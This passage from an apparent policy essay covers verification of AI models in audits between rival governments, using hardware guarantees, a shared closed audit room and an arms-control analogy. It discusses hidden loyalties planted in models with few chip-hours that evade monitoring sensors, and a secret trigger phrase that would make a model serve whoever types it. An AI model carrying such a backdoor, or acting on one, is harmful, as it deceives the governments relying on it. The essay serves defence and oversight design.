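Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would place a separate secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could copy parts of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure around both would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were less optimistic about the strongest versions, which would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

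The two governments could develop the processor together, though developing the AI chip together would be harder. But a device that can stop a chip from communicating could also let one government shut off a model that the other relies on. For such cases, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The inspecting party might then worry that the company's government could veto a justified shutdown.

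Each tool requires the governments to trust different things:

| Tool | What the inspecting party must trust | What the company could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | A public mathematical function | Almost nothing | In everyday use |
| Re-running training | The company's saved copies and the computer that re-runs the work | Data, programs and earlier versions | Open technical problems in 2025 |
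| Closed room with two computers | Its own computer | Methods that auditors can remember | Possible with existing equipment, but needs a room that both sides can secure |
| FlashProve | The proof method and its own checking program | Little, if the code matches the mathematics | Prototype in 2026 |
| Secure chips | The manufacturer and the secret key | Potentially all the files, if someone breaks the chip | Already on sale, but possibly vulnerable to states |
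| FlexHEG | The extra processor and its enclosure | Whatever the processor can read, if it leaks | Early designs in 2024 and 2025 |

The room with two computers looks like the best starting point, because each government can check the most important results with its own equipment. The inspecting party could also use FlashProve after the audit, when its experts and computer are no longer monitoring the model.

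### What the larger verification plans would add

Baker and colleagues designed their plan for agreements about AI systems that use thousands of chips for several months. It has six layers, each meant to provide largely independent evidence of compliance. The first three are security features in chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as electricity use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

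The hardware layers could show which programs and data a company used, but small changes might escape the sensors. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the sensors can account for their work to within 1 percent. Up to 73,000 chip-hours a month could then go unexplained. Someone who planted a loyalty in a model by running eight chips for a day would use 192 chip-hours. The IAEA has the same problem with measurement error at large plutonium plants.

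Whistleblowers are also more useful against large projects. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is 99.4 percent with 100 people and just under 10 percent with two. A company probably cannot hide a huge training run from most of its engineers, but one or two people with the right access might be able to plant a loyalty in a model. Even so, a witness could tell auditors whom the model favours, which Lamerton and Roger's questioners needed to know to find anything.

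Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify agreements with all six layers, but people could probably get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers based on people could start sooner. The six layers provide less redundancy for detecting hidden loyalties than for verifying limits on computing, because most of them would confirm what the company ran but not show what the model would do in untested situations.

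MIRI's report is more relevant to a joint audit. Scher and Thiergart consider how one country could find another's AI chips and check that known chips are not training a very large model, and how both could trust an evaluation of a model. For the evaluation, the countries must test the right model, protect both sides' secrets and use tests that work. Existing tools can help with the first two, but Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluation is still at an early stage.

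They also emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, which supports using a closed room instead of waiting for better chips. They also suggest designing models to follow principles the countries have agreed on, such as refusing to help violate an international agreement. The two governments could likewise write down how the negotiation model should treat each of them. That would give auditors something closer to the declared number that missile inspectors had. If the model gave one side better advice in matching situations, it would break the written standard, and nobody would have to prove that the company intended it.

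So far, companies and private evaluators have tried these arrangements more than rival governments have. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary American commitments, promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators. White also mentions Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models. That work gives a foreign government body some part in examining an American company's models, but the two countries are allies, so it offers little evidence about what a rival would accept.

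### Signing a result and arguing about it

At the end of the hypothetical audit, both teams sign a factual report, as New START's inspectors and escorts did. It lists the fingerprints, the tests, the results from each computer and any access that the company refused. It includes no conclusion about whether the model is loyal to anyone. Both governments get the full report, and the company may ask them to keep trade secrets out of the public version. OpenAI gives the complete version of Transluce's findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a government that wants to use the model would need to see the complete findings itself.

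Suppose the model favours the inspected party in 9 percent of 10,000 questions about border disputes when tested on the inspecting party's computer, but in only 4 percent when tested on the inspected party's computer. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The teams check both fingerprints again, exchange their test files and repeat the tests on a spare computer that they choose at random. If the gap remains, they record both results as an ambiguity, as inspectors did under New START.

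The governments may still disagree after both computers show 9 percent. The company could say that the model merely reflects the news stories in its training data. The auditors can substitute other pairs of countries to see whether the bias favours one particular government or the larger country in every dispute. Even a persistent bias might be accidental. Missile inspectors had a treaty definition of a warhead, but the governments would have to agree in advance on how much bias makes the model unacceptable, whatever its cause.

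One team might also hide a finding, which would be more dangerous than an open disagreement. If a team discovered a phrase that makes the model serve whoever enters it, the team could keep quiet and let its own government use the phrase later. A missile inspector who found an extra warhead had no such temptation, because he could not use the warhead. To guard against this, the governments could require both computers to record every question and answer, and let both teams read the records before anyone leaves the room. The records would also reveal each side's testing methods, so each team would need new tests for the next audit.

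The company cannot be left to settle disputes about access. Under Transluce's terms, disagreements go from its contact at OpenAI to senior executives and then to the board committee. A rival government would want a joint commission instead, but that could deadlock, as New START's did. The CargoScan dispute suggests preparing a fallback. For example, if the company refuses to let the auditors examine a set of training documents, the auditors could have the right to choose a stage of training and re-run it on the company's computers while both teams watch. Neither ministry would use the model until the governments resolved the disagreement.

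The inspected party may not mind that delay much if it has another model, while the inspecting party may have no good substitute. The inspected party also has no inspection visits of its own to lose, whereas each side in the missile treaties did. Two rivals that both build advanced models could restore that reciprocity by auditing one model from each country at the same time, under the same rules.
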